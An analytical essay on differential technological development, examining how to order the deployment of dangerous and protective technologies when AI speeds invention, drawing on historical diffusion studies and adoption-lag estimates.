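# Ordering the deployment of technologies that AI invents close together

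## What can still be ordered when inventions arrive together

Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing the risks of new technologies by changing the order in which they arrive. Its supporters want to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Most doubt that anyone can keep a useful but dangerous technology out of the world forever, so they hope that a vaccine, a detector or a safer substitute will be in place when it arrives.

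Much of the discussion is about which technologies to fund, and so invent, first. Advanced AI may remove that choice. If AI systems do most research and decades of invention happen within a few years, a dangerous technology and the protection against it may be invented at almost the same time. People might still be able to choose which to use first, because a working design usually takes years to have a real effect on the world. How long it takes depends partly on licences, factories, materials and purchasing decisions.

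### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he wrote that people can influence the rate at which technologies develop and perhaps their sequence. He defined the strategy as slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies and accelerating that of beneficial ones, which covers use as well as research. (A 2019 wording of his, quoted in the forum summary *Differential technological development*, mentions only development.) For nanotechnology, he wanted defence systems deployed before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers, and for biology, vaccines, drugs, sensors and diagnostics ahead of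 biological weapons.

Bostrom also compared dangerous technologies with one another, and preferred that superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, arrive before nanotechnology. Superintelligence has dangers of its own, but it would shorten the period between the first dangerous self-replicating machines and adequate defences against them, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) returns to the question under the heading "Preferred order of arrival" and adds that superintelligence would virtually eliminate risks from nature, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The argument needs the superintelligence to be safe. Sandberg restates the argument with that condition in *Differential Technology Development*, and notes that researchers still dispute it and that superintelligence might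 bring risks that even it could not handle.

Waiting increases exposure to state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Step risks instead come with a single transition, such as the arrival of a new technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs the two and finds that an extra year of delay to AI might reduce total risk, but hundreds of years probably would not, since another dangerous technology could arrive in the meantime. A delay meant to protect a deployment order should therefore be temporary.

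Bostrom argues in his 2014 book that a policymaker can accept what he calls the technological completion conjecture and still care when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. The conjecture is that, as long as research does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. It is a version of an old objection that trying to order technologies is futile because somebody will eventually build whatever can be built.

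Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four categories:

- Risk-increasing technologies do insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies modify a risk-increasing technology so that it does less harm. Sandberg's examples include carbon capture at power plants.
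- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying its source. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags here, since the basic car stays the same.
- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels.

The 2022 paper also claims that the strategy can help even late in the diffusion of a harmful technology, though the authors' own summary limits this to "some" harmful technologies. Low-emission energy shows how this can be true. Fossil fuels were in use everywhere long before solar power became cheap, but their harm accumulates with use, so each substitution still prevents some of it. This reasoning does not apply to a technology whose first misuse would be a catastrophe. The claim is missing from the abstract of the preprint's December 2023 revision, which presents the approach as one lens among several and no substitute for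 wider governance. The claim is also missing from the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024).

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) make the case for expecting inventions to arrive close together. They estimate that a century of technological progress would fit into ten years if total research effort rose about 600-fold over that decade, or close to one doubling a year. The increase is so large because research has diminishing returns. Each field gets harder as researchers use up its easier discoveries, and people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

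They expect such a rise mainly because of the growth of AI labour. By their March 2025 figures, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI "researchers" grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 per cent. In their conservative case, growth in AI researchers slows to fivefold a year once AI systems collectively match human researchers. Over a decade, that is still a ten-million-fold increase, which they estimate would bring more than three hundred years of progress.

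The main objection is that research takes more than thought. Some experiments have to run one after another, drug trials in people take time, and laboratories need equipment and pilot plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that ten times more cognitive effort is needed than in their simple model, and they still think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could bring it to a century's worth even if medicine did not advance.

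This is a reasonable defence of the average, but it is bad news for anyone who cares about the order in which technologies arrive, because many protective technologies are medical. An AI-driven decade might produce a great many designs for organisms and few tested vaccines. The 600-fold figure also covers only research. We can't infer from it alone how long a finished invention would take to pass trials, be manufactured and reach a billion people, even with strong AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the thinking work of researchers, engineers, managers and officials, at large scale.

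### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

As used here, invention is the point at which someone has a working method or design, before there is a product in use. Innovation is the step from that design to a first product or practice that others could take up. Adoption is the decision by one user, such as a hospital, an army or a household, to take it up. Diffusion is the technology's spread among all its possible users over time. Deployment is real use outside the laboratory, from the first use to general use.

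The stages can be far apart. Charles Babbage conceived his mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although Sandberg remarks that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. A technology may also be formally adopted before it has any real effect. In the 1960s the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. Military resentment delayed the work for many years despite a mandate, and Sandberg reports that officers may have deliberately set the codes to zeros.

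The useful measure for setting an order is the deployment gap, which is the time from a technology's invention until it has the effect that matters. A dangerous technology has that effect at its first harmful use, while a protective one must first reach sufficient coverage, which may mean most of a population or nearly every supplier of some product. For example, an attacker could misuse machines that synthesise DNA to order, and software can guard against this by screening the orders for dangerous sequences. The attacker may need only one supplier who does not screen. The screening therefore protects the public only once almost all suppliers use it, and a world in which 80 per cent of them screen might be hardly safer than one in which none do.

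The dangerous gap ends when the first misuser acts, while the protective gap ends when a large share of users have acted, including many slow ones. Adding actors therefore shortens the dangerous gap but not the protective one. Suppose each actor with access has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing the harm. The expected wait for the harm is about ten and a half years with ten such actors, and about a year and a half with a hundred.

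Some dangers begin more gradually. Bostrom contrasts self-replicating machines, where "even a single breach could be terminal", with ozone-destroying chemicals, where imperfect enforcement may be the best anyone can achieve. For such chemicals, the date to use is when accumulated emissions do serious damage.

### The margin

The time by which protection takes effect before the danger is the margin:

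Margin = (invention date + deployment gap of the dangerous technology) − (invention date + deployment gap of the protective technology)

The margin is positive if protection comes in time and negative if it comes too late. If both inventions happen on the same day, their dates cancel and the margin depends only on the gaps. The figures below are made up for illustration.

| Case | Dangerous gap | Protective gap | Margin |
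|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 8 years | 6 years | +2 years |
| Both gaps shrink fourfold | 2 years | 1.5 years | +6 months |
| Gaps shrink unevenly | 1.5 years | 4 years | −2.5 years |

Shrinking both gaps by the same factor never reverses the order, however large the factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about history, noting that if every process had sped up equally, the same events would have happened in the same order, only faster. The order can reverse only if the dangerous gap shrinks by a larger factor than the protective gap. If the dangerous gap is 8 years and the protective gap is 6, the order survives as long as the dangerous gap shrinks by less than 8/6, or 1.33, times the factor for the protective gap. In the uneven case, the dangerous gap shrinks 5.3-fold and the protective gap 1.5-fold, a ratio of about 3.6, so the order reverses.

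Faster research still causes problems. A six-month margin is positive, but elections, budgets and treaty talks do not run four times faster when research does. Six months is also small compared with the likely errors in the estimates. If each gap could be a year longer or shorter than estimated, the actual margin could be anywhere from minus 18 months to plus 30.

AI's uneven effect on different fields may also favour protection. Sandberg describes the effort by the US National Security Agency, Google and others to put new encryption in place before quantum computers can break the old kind. Quantum computers need difficult hardware, while the new encryption is largely software, so AI that sped up programming more than engineering would tend to increase the time between the protection and the threat.

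Speeding up invention alone can let a protective technology be deployed before a dangerous one when it otherwise would not be. Suppose that at the ordinary pace researchers would invent the protective technology 20 years after the dangerous one. With the same gaps of 6 and 8 years, the margin is minus 18 years. If invention speeds up tenfold and deployment does not speed up, the protective invention comes only 2 years late and the margin is zero. Any further delay to the dangerous technology then makes the margin positive. The same speedup shrinks the lead of a protective technology that would have been invented 20 years early to 2 years, and its margin falls from 22 years to 4.

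In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could hold back a single obnoxious technology, because the parts of technology and science are too intertwined. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a passage in which he allowed that attempts to keep military science separate and secret do succeed for a while, "lasting perhaps half a decade". He meant this pessimistically, but a delay of that length would be twice what is needed to cover the 2.5-year shortfall in the uneven case. However, a delay that lasted five years in von Neumann's day might last only five months against rivals who have strong AI.

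*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a risky technology, can allow for harms that are harder to mitigate once the technology is in large-scale use. Where harms do behave this way, keeping a dangerous technology at a small scale makes the protective work easier, as well as lengthening the time between the technology's invention and its large-scale use.

### Setting an order

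Someone who has to set such an order, or judge one, would need to work through roughly the following.

1. Name the pair: a particular harm, and a particular technology that would prevent or limit it. Sometimes there is no good second half. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence against AI-enabled catastrophes because it would have to work in every relevant domain, though it grants that defence could remove some of the risks.
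2. Check that order is really the aim. MichaelA (2021), in *Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, separates it from wanting a technology to arrive gradually and from simply wanting it later. Sheer delay buys time for protections nobody has thought of yet, while ordering helps only with the ones on the list.
3. Fix the two end dates, which means deciding what counts as the first harmful use and how much coverage is sufficient.
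4. Estimate both gaps from the record of comparable technologies, then estimate separately for each how much would survive strong AI. A single speed-up factor for both would hide the unevenness that matters most.
5. Look for technologies with no gap, which are dangerous as soon as the method is known. Controls on deployment come too late for these.
6. Calculate the margin, with its range of error, and choose the means to enlarge it. Licences and control of materials lengthen the dangerous gap; early purchasing and spare factory capacity shorten the protective one. MichaelA suggests tying the two together, so that work on the risky technology slows whenever the protective work falls behind.
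7. Find out who could deploy first regardless, and how soon. The dangerous gap that belongs in the formula is theirs, even if every licensed developer waits.

The early steps are difficult because of a dilemma that the historian of science David Collingridge described. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, people know too little about a technology's harms early on to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it has usually become difficult to control. Sandberg thinks people can anticipate harm more easily when it follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement is incremental, or when diffusion is slow or controlled. Rapid invention would leave much less time to observe harms as a technology improves or spreads, so the list of pairs has to be based mainly on defining features, and someone has to draw it up before the inventions exist.

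## Measuring how long past technologies took to spread

Since the 1950s, economists have measured how fast technologies spread among their possible users and how long they take to reach particular countries. Nobody keeps statistics on the deployment gap itself. Both kinds of figure help estimate it, but neither can be used directly in the formula for the margin.

### The S-shaped curve

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers took up a new, higher-yielding kind of seed. For each state and crop-reporting district, he fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land under hybrids:

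Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here Y is the share at time t, K is the ceiling at which it settles, b is the speed of the spread, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Use grows slowly at first, fastest at half the ceiling, and then levels off, which gives the curve its S shape. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes ln(81)/b years, or about 4.4/b.

These numbers can vary a great deal even for a single technology. Griliches (1960) reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that farmers in northern Illinois and parts of Iowa had hybrids on a tenth of their corn land in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. The share rose from 12 to 88 per cent in four years where b was 1 and in eight years where it was 0.5. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but the share had levelled off at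 30 to 60 per cent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land.

Griliches attributed most of these differences to profit. Seed companies went first to the areas with the largest markets, and farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more. Another reason the South started late was that hybrid corn was a method for breeding new strains, and breeders had to repeat the work for each locality, so good southern hybrids appeared only in the mid-1940s. A protective technology that needs a separate version for each pathogen would face the same delay, and persuading people to use it would not shorten the delay.

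If the adoption ceiling lies below sufficient coverage, a protective technology never takes effect, however fast it spreads. The last part of adoption is also slow. In *Time for a Change*, Grubler (1997) found that catalytic converters took 12 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the American car fleet. On a logistic curve with that speed, going from 90 to 99 per cent takes another six and a half years. Cars had replaced horses just as quickly, which Grubler thinks is probably because both last about ten to twelve years. Even if a law requires a device on every new car, older cars without it stay on the road until they wear out.

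Most technologies spread more slowly than that. In Grubler's sample of 265 American cases, which includes social changes such as literacy, the average time from 10 to 90 per cent was 41 years. Durations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42 years, and the most common were between 15 and 30 years.

Edwin Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) measured how quickly twelve innovations spread among the major firms in the coal, steel, brewing and railway industries. On average, half the firms in an industry had started to use an innovation after five to ten years, according to Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*. In a later survey, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield wrote that it generally took more than ten years from the first commercial use for all the major firms to start. Firms could also take years to complete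 the change once they had started. In another of his studies, more than 70 per cent of 30 American railways needed over eight years to switch completely to diesel locomotives.

In Mansfield's model, the share of remaining firms that adopt an innovation in a given period depends on how many firms already have it, how profitable it is and how much it costs to install. Profitability and cost accounted for about nine tenths of the differences in how fast innovations spread. This is discouraging for protective technologies, many of which cost money and earn their users nothing. A DNA supplier that screens orders, for example, pays for a benefit that goes to the public. The five to ten years it took for half the firms to adopt is therefore an optimistic guide to how fast suppliers would take up screening voluntarily.

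These curves describe past spread better than they predict future spread. Griliches later remarked that time is essentially exogenous in his logistic, which relates adoption to the date without explaining what would speed it up. Metcalfe adds that the speed and the ceiling can both change as suppliers expand and the technology improves. A curve fitted to the early years can therefore be badly wrong about later ones.

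### Dating a technology's arrival

To fit a logistic curve, a researcher needs to know what share of possible users have adopted a technology, and for most countries and most of history nobody recorded this. The surviving records are mainly totals, such as tonnes of shipping or kilowatt-hours of electricity, which also depend on how heavily each user relies on the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006) that when measures include this intensity of use, the spread of a technology no longer follows a logistic curve.

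In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) developed a method that uses totals to estimate the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. They found an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries.

They infer the date of arrival from the way growth in use slows down. Leaving out the terms for a country's income, the equation in a draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), is roughly

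log of use = constant + trend × t + c × ln(t − T)

where t is the year and T is the year of arrival. The last term adds c/(t − T) to growth each year. That is 0.2c five years after arrival, and only 0.02c after fifty years. So if use is growing much faster than the long-run trend but slowing sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. If the line is almost straight, it arrived long ago. The model explains the bend by assuming that each new version of a technology adds a lot to productivity while few versions are in use, and less as they accumulate.

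Comin and Hobijn estimate the trend and c from American data, which they trust most, and apply both to every other country, so only the constant and T vary between countries. They date steam and motor ships from an American patent of 1788, and estimate that the ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. These are the dates at which the curve fits best, and they can be much later than the first use. For example, Japan's Mitsubishi was running a steamship line to Shanghai in 1875. The Japanese curve also fits poorly, because the model cannot account for the loss of almost the whole merchant fleet in the Second World War.

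In the draft, Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates. Some records were too noisy to show a bend, and others started long after the technology had arrived. In some African countries that had gone through decolonisation or civil war, growth in use sped up, although the model requires it to slow down. Among the estimates they kept, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival was on average 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and it shrank at much the same pace before and after 1950.

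The date a technology arrives in a country is a poor guide to how much people there go on to use it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated arrival and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies, and found an average lag of 42 years between invention and arrival. Over two centuries, poor countries have been catching up with rich ones on the date of arrival but falling further behind on intensity of use. Intensity of use in non-Western countries averages 47 per cent of the Western level. If a plan needs a vaccine or a detector to be widely used everywhere, its arrival in every country isn't enough.

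### The WIPO estimates

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, applies much the same method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It adds solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The average lag is 41 years and the median is 36. Grubler's figure is also 41 years, but he measured the spread within one country, so the match is a coincidence. In the paper's text, the averages for single technologies range from 2 years for 4G networks to 117 years for spindles (cotton-spinning machinery), although its table has ships slightly higher at 119.

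The selection below shows lags in years. One country in ten has a lag at or below the figure in the last column.

| Technology | Invention date used | Countries | Average lag | Fastest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 25 | 117 | 35 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 | 39 |
| Liver transplants | 1963 | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 71 | 14 | 11 |
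| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 | 37 | 36 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 1 |
| 2G networks | 1991 | 23 | 8 | 4 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 43 | 7 | 2 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 | −1 |

An adoption lag can include both the wait for a usable product and the time that product takes to spread between countries. Spinning machinery reached the fastest tenth of countries within 35 years but took 117 on average, so most of its lag was spent spreading between countries. Electric cars reached the fastest tenth after 36 years and the average country after 37, at least among the 21 countries with usable figures. Almost all of that lag passed before the cars were ready to sell in large numbers. Faster research could shorten the wait for a usable product without doing much to speed its spread between countries.

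Adoption lags depend more on the kind of technology than on the country. In the WIPO data, differences between technologies alone account for 58 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone account for 28 per cent. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, the figures are 66 and 30 per cent. Someone estimating the lag for a new medical treatment should therefore start from the lags for other medical treatments, then adjust for the country. However, part of the technology effect comes from how researchers date inventions. If they date an invention ten years too early, every country's lag for that technology grows by ten years, which looks like a real difference between technologies.

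### How far to trust the figures

Only 57 per cent of the WIPO estimates, 1,275 of 2,233, were both plausible and statistically precise. For telephones the number was 49 out of 139, and for 2G it was 23 out of 110. Fink and colleagues call an estimate implausible if it dates a technology's arrival to more than ten years before its invention. This test removes lags that are far too short, but no similar test removes lags that are far too long, so it probably raises the average lag. It also keeps some impossible results, such as countries adopting 4G a year before anyone had launched it.

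The apparent speed-up since 1990 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the post-1990 rate is based on only three technologies, all of them mobile networks, and on 90 estimates, only 12 of which are for advanced economies. Lags fell by about 0.9 per cent for each later year of invention up to 1990, and by 5.7 per cent after 1990. They halve in about 75 years at the earlier rate and in about 12 at the later one, so extending the later rate into the future would soon predict that technologies arrive everywhere almost at once.

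The starting dates Fink and colleagues use also make the networks seem to spread faster than the other technologies. They date 2G from its launch in Finland in 1991, 3G from its launch in Japan in 2001 and 4G from its launch in Norway in 2009, but they date cellphones and electric cars from 1973 prototypes. Japan had a commercial cellular network in 1979. If cellphones were dated from that year, their average lag would be 8 years instead of 14, the same as 2G's and a year longer than 3G's. Only 4G would then have a much shorter lag, and operators could build it on masts they already had. The network figures also count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

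The newest lags are also odd because they put each technology's arrival within a year of the start of its data. Adding the average lag to the invention date gives arrival dates of 1999 for 2G, 2008 for 3G, 2011 for 4G and 2010 for electric cars, and the data series begin in 2000, 2007, 2012 and 2010. Agencies may have started counting when the technologies took off, but the estimates may instead reflect when the records began.

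Fink and colleagues write in their abstract that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The only technologies in their table from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. The abstract may have the wrong date, since the estimates average about 17 years for everything invented since 1950 and 55 years for everything earlier. The 17-year average is also a better starting point for planning, because it covers ten technologies besides the mobile networks.

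A more basic problem is that all these technologies succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose ones that are in wide use in both rich and poor countries, whereas most inventions fail, as Grubler points out. One of his examples is a protective technology, devices to catch the sparks from wood-burning locomotives, which started fires across the United States. Inventors took out more than a thousand patents on such devices in the nineteenth century, but none solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. An average lag doesn't account for this kind of failure, so a planner should ask separately how likely a protective technology is to work and to be adopted at all.

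### First use and sufficient coverage

A dangerous technology can do harm long before it reaches the average country. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The United States tested the first atomic bomb six years and seven months later, in July 1945, and bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the test. About eighty years later, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. An average adoption lag for the bomb would be meaningless, because most countries have never adopted it.

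Even six years and seven months overstates the deployment gap, because fission was a discovery and not yet an invention. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago first demonstrated a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, and the bomb test came two years and seven months later. For civil nuclear power, Grubler counts sixteen years from Fermi's reactor to the opening of the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania in 1958. The weapon was ready about thirteen years before the power station, partly because a government at war needed only a few devices that worked once, while an electricity company needed a plant that could run for years.

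Gaps can be much shorter still when people already own everything else they need. In 1830, English farm labourers began using hammers they already owned to smash the threshing machines that threatened their winter work. Grubler estimates that the attacks went from 10 to 90 per cent of their final number in 13 days. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ran on phones and computers that its users already had. The United States accounted for more than 70 per cent of global traffic to generative AI services at its launch and about 25 per cent a month later, according to Fink and colleagues, and by mid-2023 ChatGPT had roughly 500 million users a month.

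For a dangerous technology, the shortest gaps among comparable technologies are a better guide than the average, because the most capable actor will acquire it first. If the first developer is trustworthy, the danger begins when someone else copies the design. Mansfield's study of 48 commercial products gives some idea of how long copying takes. Imitators needed on average about 70 per cent of the time the innovator had taken, though for about half of the products the figure was below 40 per cent or above 100 per cent.

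For a protective technology, a planner has to add the time from invention to a first usable product to the time the product takes to spread. Grubler cites a typical span of 15 to 40 years between invention and first product, from a study of several hundred major innovations. A technology that took 15 years and then spread as fast as catalytic converters would need another 18.5 years to go from 1 to 90 per cent adoption, or about 33 years in all. If it were invented on the same day as a danger with a seven-year gap, the margin would be about minus 26 years. Some protective technologies, including Covid vaccines, have been far quicker, but a planner needs a specific reason to expect that.

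The diffusion curve should count whatever the protection depends on, such as people for a vaccine or suppliers for DNA screening. For DNA screening, the firms Mansfield studied are therefore a closer comparison than any table of countries. Adoption lags are usually too short for this purpose, because a technology can arrive long before it has much effect. Kidney transplants reached the average country in 14 years, but that figure doesn't measure how many patients could get one, and factories that had electricity took decades to use it well. Using an average adoption lag in both halves of the formula therefore makes the dangerous gap too long and the protective gap too short, and both errors overstate the margin.

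## Estimating which human delays strong AI would remove

Physical work, such as building factories, takes up part of a deployment gap. People spend the rest finding out about the technology, learning to use it and agreeing to use it. Strong AI could do most of the finding out and much of the learning, but it couldn't agree on people's behalf unless they let it make that decision too.

A planner can estimate how much of a past gap would remain with strong AI by splitting the human part into six causes. People may be unaware of the technology, lack the skills for it, need to reorganise their work around it, distrust it, have rivals inside their organisation who oppose it, or face laws and customs that hinder it. Adoption-lag statistics do not separate these causes, so the estimate has to rely on case histories and early evidence about how AI is spreading.

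### Ignorance and lack of skill

Ignorance is the easiest of these for strong AI to remove. A system that a hospital already used could read every new trial and tell the right department about it the same day. But people often don't use what is available to them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give an example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 per cent of users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. Many users had probably never thought to pick another model from the menu. A designer can remove that kind of delay for some protective technologies, for example by building screening into a DNA synthesis machine, but not for a vaccine that each person has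 to accept.

Skills are harder, because much of what an organisation knows is not written down. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI developers may therefore have to learn separately in each sector, and for complex tasks in each organisation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because people learn such tasks on the job, while nobody would find it worthwhile to train a model on the way one laboratory prepares its slides and then another for that laboratory's next small task.

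Strong AI, by definition, would have to learn on the job as people do. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Patel's website, outlines one way this might happen without retraining. People often say that new employees are not worth their pay for the first six months, but a model might be able to hold six months of experience in its context window, the material it can take into account at once. It would still need access to that material, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies and that the law may forbid it. Once AI can learn a workplace's habits quickly, the remaining delay is the time organisations take to give it access.

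Lack of skill also delays people who would misuse a technology. If strong AI supplied expertise to anyone who asked, it would shorten that delay too. An attacker would not have to wait for a hospital's permission to look at its records.

### The electrification of factories

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. The gains in factory productivity from electricity took nearly 40 years to arrive. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

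A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts, gears and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. When electricity came, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left the rest of the factory as it was, but this brought little benefit. The large gains came from giving machines their own motors, because managers could then arrange them in the order materials moved through the factory. The new kind of factory saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. It also required different buildings and ways of controlling production, and because workers had more autonomy, firms had to change how they hired and trained them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the resulting surge in American manufacturing productivity to after the First World War.

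The 40 years are a poor measure of how long reorganisation alone takes. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats David's figures for 1900, when 3 per cent of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in factories. So for the first 18 years, most factory owners had not made even the simple swap. Some were waiting for power lines and cheaper electricity, and others had steam engines that still worked. Redesigning factories that already had electricity was mostly a problem of the second half of the period.

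Strong AI could have shortened that second half considerably. A system as good as a competent engineer could have compared thousands of floor plans and noticed early that the shafts were no longer needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think firms could only have worked out the changes in organisation and process control by experimenting across many industries. Simulation could replace some of those experiments, though it predicts the flow of materials better than the reactions of a workforce. Even with a perfect plan, the owner would still have had to decide whether to scrap a working plant, and the staff would have had to decide whether to cooperate.

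The economist Tyler Cowen also compares the adoption of AI with that of electricity. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, he said that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, and that adopting strong AI would take less time than that but more than a year or two. He admitted that nobody has a good answer. His range is so wide that it could leave a comfortable margin for ordering deployments or no margin at all.

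### Distrust, internal politics and law

People often have good reason to distrust a new technology. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure partly to the tool's use of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, which meant that its predictions in the test data were in effect based on the doctor's diagnosis. They also collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

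Strong AI could probably have caught the sepsis error before any hospital bought the tool. But for some technologies people will want to see years of safe use, which AI could not produce in advance. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction but took more than two decades, because developers could not safely expand each trial much beyond the last. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that self-driving cars still meet opposition even though they are now safer than human drivers. And if people distrust a vaccine because an AI system designed it, a safety analysis from another AI system is unlikely to persuade them.

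Internal politics is a different problem, because opponents may understand the technology well but stand to lose a budget, a job or their standing. Strong AI could work out who would lose and suggest how to compensate them, but a department head with a veto could still block the technology. According to the summary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that getting AI into firms still takes a lot of selling.

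Competition can weaken this kind of opposition. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries and firms that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, might adopt AI first and drive slower organisations out of business. Economists call this Schumpeterian displacement. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) sets it against a claim by the trading firm Citadel Securities that slow institutions will prevent an AI-driven explosion in growth. Cowen agrees that political movements and protectionism may slow a more productive technology, but doubts that anyone could keep it out in the long run.

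However, competitors can displace slow organizations only where there is a market. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and no start-up can open a rival service in the same airspace. Health ministries and regulators have no competitors either, and many protective technologies depend on them. Others, like DNA screening, depend on firms that gain nothing by adopting them. Competition would therefore do more to speed up a profitable dangerous technology than the protection against it.

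Strong AI could draft a regulation or a licence application and answer every objection to it overnight, but legislators would still have to vote and judges would still have to hear the appeals. Reform could shorten these legal delays. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who point out that clinical trials take years and stop there, instead of asking whether testing could be faster and how to reform the regulator. However, regulators can also use approval rules to hold back a dangerous technology, so a reform that speeds up every approval may not improve the order of deployment.

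### The dispute over how fast AI will spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They think any technology can spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, however fast AI methods improve. Plenty of historical evidence supports them. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and about a century passed before steam powered ships and locomotives. For AI itself, they cite figures from August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

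Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel quotes, thinks that earlier technologies are the wrong comparison for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person. He says that AGI will be able to do whatever lets skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants fit into an economy straight away. Immigrants do most of the adapting themselves, whereas an electric motor could not find out what was wrong in a factory and propose a new layout.

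The analogy between AI systems and skilled immigrants is strong on skill and initiative but weaker on law. When a skilled immigrant arrives, the law already allows people to sign contracts, hold professional licences and answer for their mistakes in court. Even so, a foreign doctor may wait years for permission to practise, and governments limit how many immigrants they admit. If AI systems fitted in only as quickly as foreign doctors do, some protective technologies would still be late.

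Patel goes further and calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for not admitting that today's models can't do the work. He argues that if models were like human employees, firms would find them easier to take on than people. A model could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and employers would avoid the risk of a bad hire because every copy of a vetted model would be equally good. Firms hire people all the time despite slow onboarding and that risk, so he concludes that the models lack something important, chiefly the ability to learn on the job.

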